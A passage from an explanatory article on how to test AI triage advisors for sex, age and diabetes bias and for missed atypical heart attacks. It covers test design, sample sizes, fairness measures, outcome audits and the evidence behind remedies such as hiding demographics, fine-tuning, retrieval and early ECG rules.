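| Edinburgh interviews, pain classed as typical | 77% | 59% | 87% | 81% |

The gap nearly disappears with the Edinburgh figures for any chest pain. Men do worse in the last row, which assumes that the advisor responds to how patients describe their pain. Ferry and colleagues found that 81% of women with type 1 heart attacks used words such as heavy, tight or crushing, compared with 64% of men.

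In every row, the same advisor misses 40% of heart attacks without the sign, yet it can look biased against women, fair, or biased against men. Even if it missed all of them, the gap between the sexes in the US registry would be only about 10 percentage points. A tester should therefore measure sensitivity separately for each presentation, then combine the results using real symptom frequencies, preferably more than one set.

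### Choosing conditions and writing the cases

The best conditions to test are emergencies in which a delay of hours does harm, textbook signs are often missing, and a common harmless illness looks similar.

| Emergency | With textbook signs | Without them | Harmless illness that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Crushing chest pain, sweating | Nausea and weakness | Stomach upset |
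| Stroke | Drooping face, weak arm | Sudden dizziness, vomiting, unsteadiness | Inner-ear problem |
| Pneumonia | Fever, cough, breathlessness | Weakness, poor appetite, normal temperature | Passing cold |

The harmless cases are needed to measure overtriage.

The tester then writes versions of each case for different kinds of patient. Two sexes, three ages (45, 65 and 85) and diabetes present or absent make 12 kinds. Each kind needs one version with textbook signs and one without, so each emergency has 24 versions. Comparing them can show the effect of the stated group, the effect of the presentation and any interaction between the two, such as an advisor underrating nausea only in women.

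The two presentations should be equally dangerous, with the same underlying illness and the same time since it began. Otherwise, an advisor might do worse on the cases without textbook signs only because they are milder. The test of ChatGPT Health compared textbook strokes and allergic reactions with asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, so it could not separate the effect of the presentation from that of the disease.

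Adding any detail to a case can change a model's answer. When Aljohani and colleagues added a line to children's emergency cases stating that the family spoke English, the triage level from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed in 19% of cases. A line about stable housing lowered the urgency in 18%. To test the effect of diabetes, it is therefore better to compare "type 2 diabetes" with "no diabetes" than with a case that doesn't mention diabetes.

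Some added details should change the answer. A model that gave every patient level 3 would have a flip rate of zero, so Aljohani and colleagues also added signs of danger. When they added new confusion as a symptom, Qwen2.5-7B raised the urgency in 78% of cases, and a version they had trained further for triage raised it in 89%. A tester could add crushing chest pain to the description of a painless heart attack and check that the advisor recommends emergency care.

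It makes sense to test an advisor on both hospital cases and cases written in the style of a triage handbook. Handbook-style cases alone can make a model look more stable than it is. When Aljohani and colleagues added a demographic detail, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B kept the same triage level in 74% of tests on handbook-style cases and 47% of tests on hospital cases. But hospital records can also be incomplete. Young and Matthews point out that their record-based cases left out how the patient looked, whether the patient could walk and how the symptoms had developed.

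The test also needs borderline cases. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues added to some prompts a remark that could sway the tool, such as someone playing down the symptoms. In borderline vignettes, where two triage levels were acceptable, the tool's answer shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. About half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care. The remarks had no significant effect on undertriage in vignettes with a single correct level. An effect of sex or age could likewise appear only in borderline cases.

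### Deciding what the right advice is

A hospital's past triage levels are a poor standard, because they include the nurses' mistakes. Young and Matthews used nurses' levels as their reference, and they caution that "undertriage" in their study means disagreement with those levels.

A better starting point is patients whose diagnosis was later confirmed by tests such as troponin and an X-ray of the coronary arteries. The tester gives the advisor only what the patient could have reported at the start. Clinicians who don't know the diagnosis then decide how urgently someone with that description should act.

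Both standards are useful because the confirmed diagnosis shows whether the advisor missed an emergency, and the clinicians' judgement shows whether anyone could reasonably have recognised it. If a 45-year-old man with a heart attack reports only mild nausea, most clinicians might also tell him to stay at home. An advisor that gives the same advice has missed the heart attack but done no worse than those clinicians would.

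Clinicians should rate the versions of a case for different ages and for diabetes separately, because age and diabetes can change the right advice. Different clinicians should rate the woman's and the man's versions, because someone who saw both would realise what the test was about. If the two versions get different ratings, the tester needs to resolve the difference before using the ratings to judge the AI.

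High agreement among the clinicians is reassuring only if they worked independently. According to the peer review file of the ChatGPT Health study, the three physicians who set its triage levels agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.90). But one of the three had compiled the guidelines that all of them used, which probably made agreement easier.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues later had another physician review some answers to the same vignettes. They looked more closely at 15 answers on which this physician had disagreed with the official level or with both AI judges. The physician's preferred level fell within the official range for only six of them. Because the researchers chose these answers for the disagreement, the result doesn't generalize to all 60 vignettes, but it does show that a second team may not accept the first team's standard.

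### How many cases a test needs

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of sex, but their test was too small to rule out a large one. In vignettes whose only correct triage level was "within 24 to 48 hours" or "emergency department now", ChatGPT Health undertriaged women in 19 of 112 responses and men in 16 of 112. The odds ratio was 1.96 (confidence interval 0.51 to 7.53), which is higher than the ratio of about 1.2 from the raw counts because it compares women and men within the same vignette.

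If the tool undertriaged men in 10% of responses to a vignette, the interval would be consistent with a rate anywhere from 5% to 46% for women. The comparison by race happened to produce the same counts. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that its wide interval reflected "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity", and the same is true of the interval for sex.

The 224 responses also came from only 14 vignettes, based on seven scenarios. One asthma scenario accounted for 28 of the 35 undertriaged responses. Running the same vignettes another thousand times would show more precisely how ChatGPT Health triages women and men with that kind of asthma attack, but not how it triages those with heart attacks.

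To estimate an overall error rate, repeated runs are worth much less than new cases. If there are *m* runs per case and the correlation between runs of the same case is *r*, then *N* responses are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent cases. The 112 responses for women were eight runs of each of 14 vignettes. With a correlation of 0.8, they would be worth about 17 cases.

For two separate groups of cases with true error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

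7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Comparison | Error rates | Independent cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks without and with chest pain, in the example above | 40% and 5% | About 20 |
| A moderate difference in undertriage | 15% and 10% | About 680 |
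| Women and men, in the example above with US registry figures | 20% and 16% | About 1,500 |
| Women and men, at the rates seen in ChatGPT Health | 17% and 14% | About 2,900 |

The first and third rows describe the same advisor with the same fault. About 20 heart attacks with chest pain and 20 without would be enough to show that the advisor does badly when there is no chest pain. Detecting the resulting gap between the sexes would take 1,500 women and 1,500 men. A team with a small budget should therefore start by comparing presentations.

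Testing with counterfactual pairs takes fewer cases because each case serves as its own comparison. If an advisor undertriages only the woman in 7.5% of pairs and only the man in 2.5%, the difference is also five points, but about 300 pairs are enough to detect it. The smaller sample is enough only for testing the effect of the patient's stated group.

### Separating real differences from random ones

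Some pairs get different answers by chance. The noise floor, the rate at which two runs of an identical text give different answers, varies greatly between models. Aljohani and colleagues ran 352 cases five times on each of ten models. Seven models gave the same answer every time, but MedGemma-4B-PT gave five matching answers in only 3.7% of cases, and the researchers excluded it from the bias tests.

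The noise floor should come from the same model, settings and hosting service as the main test. Young and Matthews measured it for only one of their five models, and through a different service.

Subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate can hide a real bias. Suppose an advisor recommends emergency care in 90% of runs when a case describes a man and 80% when it describes a woman. Two runs of the man's version will differ 18% of the time, and two runs of the woman's version 32%, for an average noise floor of 25%. One run of each version will differ 26% of the time. The flip rate is therefore only one percentage point above the noise floor, although the advisor recommends emergency care ten percentage points more often for the man.

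If *p*<sub>w</sub> and *p*<sub>m</sub> are the chances that the woman and the man get emergency advice, the flip rate exceeds the average noise floor by only (*p*<sub>w</sub> − *p*<sub>m</sub>)². For example, if their chances differ by 0.1, the flip rate is only 0.01 above the floor.

The direction of the flips shows such a bias more clearly, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.1. In the example, 18% of pairs flip against the woman and 8% against the man, a ratio of 2.25. Testers should report the ratio with the net difference, here 10 pairs per 100, because a ratio of 2 could come from 20 flips versus 10 or from 2 versus 1.

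Opposite biases can also cancel out in an overall ratio. An advisor that underrates chest pain in women and abdominal pain in men might have a ratio of 1. Testers should therefore calculate a separate ratio for each condition and presentation. They should also run each version several times to compare how often the advisor recommends emergency care.

### What to report, and why fairness measures can disagree

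The main results should be the advisor's sensitivity for emergencies with and without textbook signs, and its overtriage rate for harmless cases, in each patient group. The tester should also report the worst group's results, because an average can hide them. Young and Matthews cite a study of software that guessed gender from photographs and was wrong for fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

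Some group will score lowest, though, even if the advisor is equally sensitive in all of them. If its true sensitivity is 90% in each of 12 patient groups and the test has 50 emergencies per group, the lowest measured sensitivity will typically be about 83% by chance alone. Testing that group again with new cases would show whether the weakness is real.

An advisor can't always perform equally for two patient groups on every measure. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women report the same complaint, and 100 of the men and 50 of the women are having heart attacks. For both sexes, the advisor catches 90% of the heart attacks, and 30% of the people it sends to hospital are having one. It therefore sends 23% of the men who aren't having a heart attack to hospital, compared with 11% of the women who aren't.

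| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks caught | 90 of 100 | 45 of 50 |
| People sent to hospital | 300 | 150 |
| Sent needlessly | 210 of 900 (23%) | 105 of 950 (11%) |

Overtriage is twice as common in men. Making it equal would require the advisor to miss more heart attacks in one sex, or to make its warnings less reliable in one sex than in the other. Young and Matthews cite a proof by Chouldechova that, except in a few special cases, conflicts like this are unavoidable whenever a condition is more common in one group.

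Calibration can similarly conflict with equal treatment of pairs. A triage scale is calibrated across groups if patients at the same level have the same risk regardless of group. Suppose certain symptoms mean a 6% chance of a heart attack in a man and 3% in a woman. An advisor that puts both at level 2 treats the pair equally, but its level 2 then means twice as much risk for men as for women. Putting the man at level 2 and the woman at level 3 might be better calibrated, but the advisor would then treat every such pair unequally.

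Neither measure shows whether the advice is right. Both risks are well above the earlier example's threshold of about 1%, so an advisor that told the woman to stay at home would be wrong no matter how well calibrated it was.

Calibration can also look good when an advisor is biased, because small biases barely affect it. Suppose 1,000 women are at level 3 and hospitals admit 43% of them. If an advisor wrongly moves another 40 women down from level 2, where the admission rate is 58%, the rate at level 3 rises by only 0.6 points, to 43.6%. Young and Matthews accepted a difference of up to 3 points between the sexes. Calibration is still worth checking, but it can't replace sensitivity or counterfactual pairs in a search for missed emergencies.

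### Testing more than one format, and a whole conversation

The answer format can change the result, so testers should run every version of a case in more than one format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend using both free text and a forced choice of triage level. In one of their experiments, which used 17 scenarios they had created, accuracy rose by 6.4 points when the models received ordinary patient messages and could answer freely. In the other, which used the 60 ChatGPT Health vignettes, a similar change lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

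Judging free-text answers introduces more errors. The team's two AI judges disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to patient-style messages. Adding the missing level for same-day care would remove one cause of disagreement. Removing the patient's sex from each answer before judging it would also help, because knowing that the patient is a woman could bias the judge.

Testing a single answer is also incomplete when an advisor normally asks questions. In the patient-style test, 37% of the free-text answers contained at least one direct question, but the models received no reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for test conversations in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance. Every model would then get the same reply to the same question, rather than one made up by another AI during the test.

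For a painless heart attack, the script might begin with nausea and weakness. The patient answers "no" if asked about chest pain and mentions diabetes if asked about other illnesses. The tester can then check whether the advisor asks about other illnesses, and whether it wrongly gives less urgent advice because there is no chest pain. If it tells the patient to go to hospital only if chest pain develops, the patient could next say that there is still no pain but the weakness is getting worse. Some scripts should have vague or confused replies, since many older patients could not give clear ones.

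Scripts can't show what people will leave out or whether they will follow the advice. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considers real-world triage the decisive test of AI programs that advise patients, and he thinks human clinicians still have the advantage there.

### Checking advice against what happened later

Researchers can study real patients by finding out what happened to those the advisor told to stay at home. They already do this for emergency departments with Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE), introduced by Liberman and Newman-Toker (2018). SPADE uses large sets of patient records to link a symptom, such as dizziness, with a disease that doctors may have missed, such as stroke.

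The analysis can look back or forward in time. *Looking back* starts with people admitted with a stroke and checks whether an emergency department had recently sent them home with a harmless diagnosis. The nine-state stroke study did this. *Looking forward* starts with everyone sent home with dizziness and counts later strokes. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* suggests first looking back to find which symptoms and diseases doctors most often confuse, and then monitoring those by looking forward.

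Some people who ask for advice will soon have a stroke unrelated to their symptoms, so researchers need to know how many of these to expect. Suppose an AI advisor tells 100,000 people with dizziness that they can stay at home. In the next 30 days, hospitals admit 60 of them with strokes, compared with 20 in each later 30-day period. The extra 40 are probably strokes that had already begun, or were giving warning signs, when those people asked for advice.

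Comparing groups in this way requires very large samples. To distinguish 40 missed strokes per 100,000 people in one group from 60 in another, researchers would need about 200,000 people in each. Dhaliwal's (2018) editorial on the method describes data sets of tens of thousands of patients, which would be too small for this comparison.

A retrospective study is more practical for an AI advisor. Researchers could ask people admitted with heart attacks whether they had consulted a chatbot in the previous month and, if so, ask permission to read the conversation. The share of these users whom the chatbot had told to seek emergency care would directly estimate its sensitivity. Researchers could calculate this separately for patients with and without chest pain, and for women, older people and people with diabetes. This design could not measure the overtriage rate, because everyone in the study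 would have had a heart attack.

Insurance claims can supply many cases, but they don't include chatbot conversations. *Factors Associated With Potentially Missed Diagnosis of Appendicitis in the Emergency Department* applied SPADE to a database of more than 75 million people insured by one US company. To study an AI advisor the same way, its developer would have to link conversations to such records with users' consent. Users who agreed might differ from those who refused.

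Even with that link, SPADE measures errors on average. *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* notes that SPADE's results are hard to interpret for an individual patient. Someone who had a stroke two weeks after the advisor told them to stay at home may have had no sign of it at the time. Clinicians would need to read a sample of the conversations to see which emergencies the advisor could have recognised.

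Automated searches can help find those conversations, but many of the cases they flag contain no error. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes using SPADE to filter out cases in which the earlier symptoms could not plausibly have come from the later disease. This filter may wrongly discard rare or poorly understood presentations. For example, if its list of plausible heart attack symptoms omits weakness, it will discard the atypical cases that the audit is meant to find.

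The most serious weakness of an audit of real outcomes is that it doesn't count patients who never get the right diagnosis as missed cases. Studies of human triage have the same weakness. Test cases with a confirmed diagnosis and a fixed correct answer avoid it, so an audit should supplement them, not replace them.

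## Which remedies have evidence behind them

Hiding a patient's sex can stop an AI advisor from treating women's chest pain as less urgent than men's, but it doesn't help the advisor recognize a serious condition in a patient who has no chest pain. Most remedies that researchers have tried in language models address the first problem, where the advice changes with the patient's stated group. The best evidence on patients without textbook signs comes from hospitals and predates these models.

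### Hiding who the patient is

The simplest remedy is to delete the patient's name, sex and age before the model reads the case. Young and Matthews tried this in their emergency triage test, along with two changes to the instructions. The first figure in each cell is the model's agreement with the nurses' triage levels (weighted kappa), and the second is its flip rate.

| Model | Standard instructions | Name, sex and age hidden | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning |
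|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60, 11.7% | 0.58, 0.5% | 0.60, 11.7% | 0.01, 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.54, 12.0% | 0.45, 11.9% | 0.51, 11.3% | 0.36, 57.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.50, 12.7% | 0.46, 13.5% | 0.43, 34.3% | 0.37, 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.46, 9.9% | 0.42, 4.8% | 0.42, 38.1% | 0.27, 46.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.44, 43.8% | 0.21, 63.5% | 0.37, 48.9% | −0.02, 63.9% |

Gemini's fall from 11.7% to 0.5% was to be expected, because hiding these details makes the two copies of a case identical and so removes any consistent difference between them, whatever the model. The more important result is that hiding them also reduced agreement with the nurses in all five models.

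The nurses' levels are an imperfect standard, so a small fall in agreement with them does not necessarily mean worse triage. DeepSeek's larger fall, from 0.54 to 0.45, is more likely to reflect worse triage. A likely reason is that the model no longer had the patient's age.

Young and Matthews therefore also tried hiding the name and sex but keeping the age. The ratio of flips against women to flips against men was 0.95 in Gemini and 1.25 in DeepSeek, down from 2.15 in DeepSeek with all the details present. They conclude that age accounts for the rest of DeepSeek's bias. That conclusion is doubtful, because both copies of a case give the same age, so hiding the name and sex makes them identical again, and a model can't consistently favour one of two identical texts.

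Young and Matthews collected one answer per pair in this experiment, which suggests that the 1.25 comes from comparing that answer with the model's answer to the original case, where the patient's sex was still stated. The ratio therefore describes how the advice changes when the sex is removed, not any bias that remains afterwards.

However, real patients differ in more than a name and a word, and the rest of a record can hint at who they are. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 indirect cues, such as insurance and earlier visits, on GPT-4o mini, using 220 emergency records from Boston. Each cue was one added sentence with a favourable and an unfavourable version. For about three quarters of the cues, the average triage level differed significantly between the two versions. Chance alone would produce one or two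 such differences among 32.

Some of the sentences contained real medical information. For example, the uninsured patient had delayed seeking care, and another had left hospital within the past two weeks. The records still stated the patient's sex, race and age, so the experiment doesn't show how much bias would remain after hiding them, but it does show how readily a model's output changes with other details. GPT-4o mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, and White patients in the data were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same triage level.

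Hiding age and sex can make advice the same for two people with the same symptoms, but it doesn't make that advice correct, and it also removes useful evidence. Some emergencies, such as a pregnancy outside the womb, happen only to women. Losing this evidence matters most for patients without textbook signs, whose age may be one of the few reasons to suspect a heart problem.

### Changing the instructions

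The fairness instruction was for the models to judge only clinical severity and ignore demographics. It worked best in Gemini, where the ratio of flips against women to flips against men fell from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of agreement. In DeepSeek, which had put women at the greatest disadvantage, the ratio barely changed (2.15 to 2.12).

The same instruction roughly tripled or quadrupled the flip rate in Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-4.1 Nano had treated women and men almost equally, but with the instruction it rated the man less urgent in about 21 of every 100 pairs and the woman less urgent in about 17. That net disadvantage to men is about as large as DeepSeek's original disadvantage to women. Young and Matthews suspect that the instruction draws a model's attention to the details it is supposed to ignore.

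Aljohani and colleagues gave a similar instruction in every run of their test on children's cases, listing race, language, insurance, housing and other details as invalid reasons for a triage level. The nine models they analysed still changed the level in 5% to 41% of tests when one such detail appeared. Because no run omitted the instruction, the test can't show whether it helped.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning did much worse. Young and Matthews told the models to consider the complaint, then the vital signs, then the resources the patient would need, before choosing a level. Agreement with the nurses fell in all five models, and flips rose in four. The fifth model, Gemini, kept a low flip rate because it gave nearly every patient the same level. It put 93% of cases at level 1, where the nurses had put 17%.

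With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek's net disadvantage to women roughly doubled, from about 4 to 9 pairs per 100, because flips became much more common. This happened even though its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35.

Errors in the nurses' levels can't explain these results, since no reasonable standard would put 93% of these patients at level 1. Young and Matthews think that when a model lists risk factors one by one, it treats each as another reason for urgency. Nemotron's levels ended up unrelated to the nurses', so a technical fault is also possible, such as software reading the wrong number from a long answer. None of the five was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering, so the result may not apply to the many newer models that are.

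### Worked examples

Developers can also put solved cases in the prompt. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this on 300 messages that patients had sent to an online medical service. Six models sorted the messages into self-care, a routine visit, review within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care, with zero, four or twelve solved cases in the prompt.

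The models' average score rose from 0.35 with no examples to 0.36 with four and 0.41 with twelve, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the four categories equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, from 0.37 to 0.48. Llama 3.1 8B got worse with four examples and better with twelve, while Qwen3-8B did best with four. More examples therefore don't reliably help, so a developer would have to test each model separately.

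Only 26 of the messages described emergencies. Given twelve examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 17 of the 26 emergencies (65%, confidence interval 46% to 85%) and recommended review within 24 to 48 hours for the other nine. GPT-4o mini flagged 62 of the 63 messages that needed urgent or emergency care, but its overall score was lower, probably because it rated some messages as more urgent than they were.

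Zhou and Li deliberately chose clear cases as examples. That makes sense for explaining the categories, but it could teach a model that emergencies look like textbook cases. Adding an example of a heart attack with only nausea and weakness would be a simple way to test whether this remedy can work for atypical presentations. The test messages would also need to include harmless stomach upsets, to check whether the model started sending everyone with nausea to hospital.

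### Further training on triage cases

Aljohani and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, by training it further on about 117,000 children's cases with the triage levels nurses had assigned, plus 245 cases in the style of a triage handbook. When they added a social or practical detail to a case, the fine-tuned model changed its triage level in 5.3% of tests, the lowest rate among the nine models, compared with 16.0% for the original.

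The modified model still responded to new information. When the researchers added that a child was having a seizure on arrival, it raised the urgency in every case, while the original did so in 86%. But a seizure is an obvious danger sign, and a model can react to one and still miss an illness that causes only weakness.

Three quarters of the fine-tuned model's remaining changes were towards less urgent care. Mentioning a busy night or weekend lowered the urgency it assigned in 10.5% of cases, compared with 7.1% for the original model. Aljohani and colleagues warn that the model may have inherited biases from the nurses' triage levels.

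The fine-tuned model was again among the steadiest on a second set of handbook-style cases. Both that set and the training data contain 245 handbook-style cases. If these are the same cases, the second test provides little evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

The method could transfer to adults more easily than the result. Children very rarely have heart attacks, and the audit didn't vary sex, age or diabetes. A model trained on adult records could also learn the nurses' mistakes, such as those nurses in Oman made when heart attacks resembled indigestion.

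### Looking up guidelines and past cases

Retrieval software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Hang Sheung Wong and Tsz Kwan Wong, two emergency doctors in Hong Kong, describe a system they built this way in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026). It gives DeepSeek-V3 up to two sections of the local triage guidelines and a few similar cases from 3,000 earlier visits. They tested it on notes from 236 real visits, using triage levels set by experienced nurses as the standard. Agreement with the nurses' levels (weighted kappa) rose from 0.80 to 0.90, about the same as the agreement between two of those nurses (0.89).

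Most of the gain was in overtriage. Hong Kong has five triage levels, which the two doctors combined into immediate, urgent and non-urgent. The first two rows of the table follow from their accuracy figures for each group.

| Error | Model alone | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate patients rated urgent | 0 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| Urgent patients rated non-urgent | 4 of 82 | 0 of 82 |
| Patients overtriaged | 68 of 236 (28.8%) | 30 of 236 (12.7%) |

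Total undertriage was similar (1.7% against 1.3%), but the kind of error changed. At that hospital, urgent patients typically wait about half an hour and non-urgent patients about four hours. Retrieval therefore avoided four long waits but delayed three patients who needed care at once. With numbers this small, either difference could be due to chance.

Wong and Wong also checked what happened to the patients later. Of the 130 who needed substantial treatment or admission, or who became critically ill, the system with retrieval had rated 124 immediate or urgent, compared with 122 for the model alone and 117 for the hospital's triage nurses. The experienced nurses had also rated non-urgent the six patients that the system with retrieval did, so they had seen no signs of urgency in the notes either. These six could easily include patients without textbook signs, though some may have needed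 only routine treatment.

Their model without retrieval also reasoned in structured steps, and its agreement with the experienced nurses was still 0.80. So step-by-step reasoning doesn't have to ruin triage, contrary to what Young and Matthews suggest, although the two studies used different models and cases.

Whether retrieval helps with atypical presentations probably depends on what the software looks up. The Hong Kong system prioritises guideline sections on life-threatening conditions, so it could retrieve guidance on heart attacks for a patient with nausea. But it also predicts which specialty will treat the patient and searches only that specialty's past cases. If it wrongly predicts that a vomiting patient needs a surgeon, it will compare her with other surgical patients and may repeat the mistake.

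The article reports its results by age and sex in an appendix, as exploratory findings. The study had only 46 immediate patients, too few to rule out a serious gap between women and men, and it did not compare patients with and without diabetes.

### Proposals still waiting for a test

Several sensible remedies have little or no direct evidence. One, recommended in Wong's headache study, is to decide how urgent a case is before naming a diagnosis. Zhou and Li asked their models only for an urgency category but didn't compare this with asking for a diagnosis first.

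A must-not-miss checklist would list the dangerous conditions that an advisor has to consider before it tells someone to wait. For a 57-year-old with diabetes and nausea, the list would include a heart attack. The advisor would then compare the combined chance of the dangerous conditions with the threshold for a hospital visit. This remedy directly addresses the absence of textbook signs, but it would likely lead to overtriage. If models treat every risk they list as a reason for urgency, as Young and Matthews suspect, a checklist could make overtriage worse.

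Follow-up questions should help too, since Auger and Scott found that GPT-5.2's advice on headaches was unsafe far more often when facts were missing. But Srirag and colleagues found that models made little use of what patients said later in a conversation. An advisor that asks about diabetes also has to change its advice when the patient says yes. No study has measured whether asking follow-up questions makes an advisor better at recognising heart attacks without chest pain.

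Another idea is to use AI as a second reader. Wong and Wong propose that their system run in the background and alert a senior nurse when it rates a patient as more urgent than the triage nurse did. Zhou and Li simulated a version with two models, in which a person reviews every message the models disagree on. The models disagreed on 32% to 43% of messages, and the simulation assumed the reviewer was always right. This design would also miss any emergency that both models underrate in the same way, which is a real risk when symptoms are atypical.

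Young and Matthews suggest that a clinician should confirm every level 1 or 2 that an AI assigns. This would catch overtriage, but a heart attack that the AI missed is more likely to be at level 3, where no clinician would have to check the rating.

### Early ECG rules

Hospitals have long had to decide which patients need an ECG before a doctor has seen them. The target is to do the ECG within ten minutes of arrival, but registration and triage usually take up that time, according to *Performance of Emergency Department Screening Criteria for an Early ECG*, so staff use screening rules, which differ between hospitals. US guidelines call for an ECG for chest discomfort "or other symptoms suggestive of STEMI". Seth Glickman, who led the development of one screening rule, told MDedge in *Rule Predicts Which ED Patients Need Immediate ECG* that hospitals have trouble with the second part.

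*Development and validation of a prioritization rule* (2012) describes a rule based on age and symptoms that Glickman, Shofer and colleagues built using data on more than three million patients. They wanted it to also work for the third of heart attack patients who have no chest pain. Among the patients they had set aside for testing, the rule flagged 91.9% of those with STEMI.

They also report that 99.98% of the patients whom the rule didn't flag had no STEMI. This figure is less informative because STEMI is rare among emergency department patients. If 20 of 10,000 patients had a STEMI, a rule that flagged nobody would be right about 99.8% of the patients. Neither percentage shows how many people would have an unnecessary ECG, which is the rule's main drawback.

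A triage change at a hospital in Taiwan shows how such a rule can work. *A modified cardiac triage strategy reduces door to ECG time* cites criteria for patients who are over 50 or have diabetes and who arrive with upper abdominal pain, nausea, breathlessness or sweating. Before the change, these patients waited according to their ordinary triage level. Afterwards, patients with STEMI got an ECG sooner.

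The woman in Georgia would have met these criteria, but her first ECG showed nothing specific. An ECG rule can find only the heart attacks that show on an ECG, so other patients still need blood tests and observation.

These rules are the best-supported remedy for cases missed because the patient has no chest pain, but they depend on knowing the patient's age, which some fairness remedies hide. A developer could build one into an AI advisor fairly easily. However, a false alarm that leads to a quick and painless test in an emergency department would mean a trip to hospital for someone at home, and a rule that sent in everyone over 50 with nausea would overtriage a great many people.

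### Separate troponin thresholds for women and men

Healthy women tend to have less troponin in their blood than healthy men, so a single threshold can miss heart damage in women. In the High-STEACS trial, ten hospitals switched at randomly assigned times to a more sensitive troponin test with a lower threshold for women (16 nanograms per litre) than for men (34). *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports the results for 48,282 patients. The switch raised the number of women found to have heart damage by 42% and the number of men by 6%.

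Finding more cases did not clearly help. The share of women with heart damage who had another heart attack or died of heart disease within a year was 18% before the switch and 17% after it. The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.11 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.33), which is compatible with a small benefit or a moderate harm.

One reason may be that diagnosis didn't lead to equal treatment. After the switch, 15% of women with heart damage had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 34% of men, and 16% received a statin, compared with 26%. Some of this difference may be appropriate, because heart damage can have causes that these treatments don't address.

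In the smaller study that came before the trial, *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, a quarter of the women whose heart attacks only the new test detected died or had another heart attack within a year, compared with 4% of women without a heart attack. But *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* summarises Swedish data on 12,489 patients that also show more diagnoses without a clear improvement in outcomes (hazard ratio 0.91, interval 0.80 to 1.03).

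The benefit also depends on the test. *Sex-Specific Cut-Offs for High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* describes 2,734 patients tested for troponin T, a different form of the protein. Separate thresholds changed the diagnosis of only two women and one man.

Separate blood-test thresholds for men and women improve detection by using the patient's sex rather than hiding it. They help only after someone has ordered the test, so they can't help a person asking a chatbot whether to go to hospital. They also do little for patients with atypical symptoms in particular, since most of the additional women the newer test identified in Ferry and colleagues' study had typical pain.

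### Teaching women the symptoms

HeartBot is a chatbot that teaches women about heart attacks by text message. It doesn't give triage advice, but a woman who knows that nausea can be a symptom might go to hospital sooner or mention the nausea to an advisor. In *AI HeartBot to Increase Women’s Awareness and Knowledge of Heart Attacks*, Fukuoka, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested it on 92 women, who each had one conversation of about 13 minutes. The women rated how sure they were that they could recognise a heart attack, tell it from other problems, call an ambulance and reach a hospital within an hour.

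All four confidence ratings were higher four to six weeks later. Confidence in recognising the symptoms rose most, with an adjusted odds ratio of 7.1 (interval 3.5 to 13.2). But the study had no comparison group, and confidence can rise without any gain in knowledge. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared HeartBot with text conversations led by a person. The person-led conversations did better on every question except the one about calling an ambulance, where the difference was not significant.

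That HeartBot followed a fixed script. A new version uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, restricted to material that heart specialists have written. *Short-Term Efficacy of the Artificial Intelligence HeartBot II in Increasing Awareness* (Fukuoka, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this version with 200 women, half of whom will wait 12 weeks before using it. The researchers expect to publish the results later in 2027. The main outcome is again the women's confidence, so the trial won't show whether they recognise real heart attacks sooner or make more unnecessary visits.

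### How the remedies compare

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they reduce either failure. A remedy tested in a large study ranks lower if the study measured something else.

| Remedy | Evidence | Effect of the stated group | Effect of the presentation | Cost in overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Early ECG rules | Tested on a very large number of patients, but not in AI advisors | Not a target | Yes, for STEMI | Extra ECGs in hospital, probably many extra visits if used at home |
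| 2. Hiding name and sex | Certain to equalise advice when nothing else differs | Yes, except for indirect cues | No | Unclear; hiding age as well lowered agreement with nurses |
| 3. Separate troponin thresholds | Randomised trial; more cases found, outcomes not clearly better | Corrects a test that missed women | Little | Some extra diagnoses |
| 4. Fine-tuning | One audit, on children's cases | Yes for social details; sex, age and diabetes untested | Untested | Unclear |
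| 5. Retrieval | 236 visits to one hospital | No clear evidence | Untested | Cut overtriage by more than half |
| 6. Worked examples | 300 messages, 26 of them emergencies | Untested | Untested | Varies by model |
| 7. Teaching women the symptoms | 92 women, no comparison group | Not a target | Possible, through the patient | Unmeasured |
| 8. Fairness instruction | Reduced the bias in one of two models that disadvantaged women, and raised flips sharply in two others | Unreliable | No | Varies by model |
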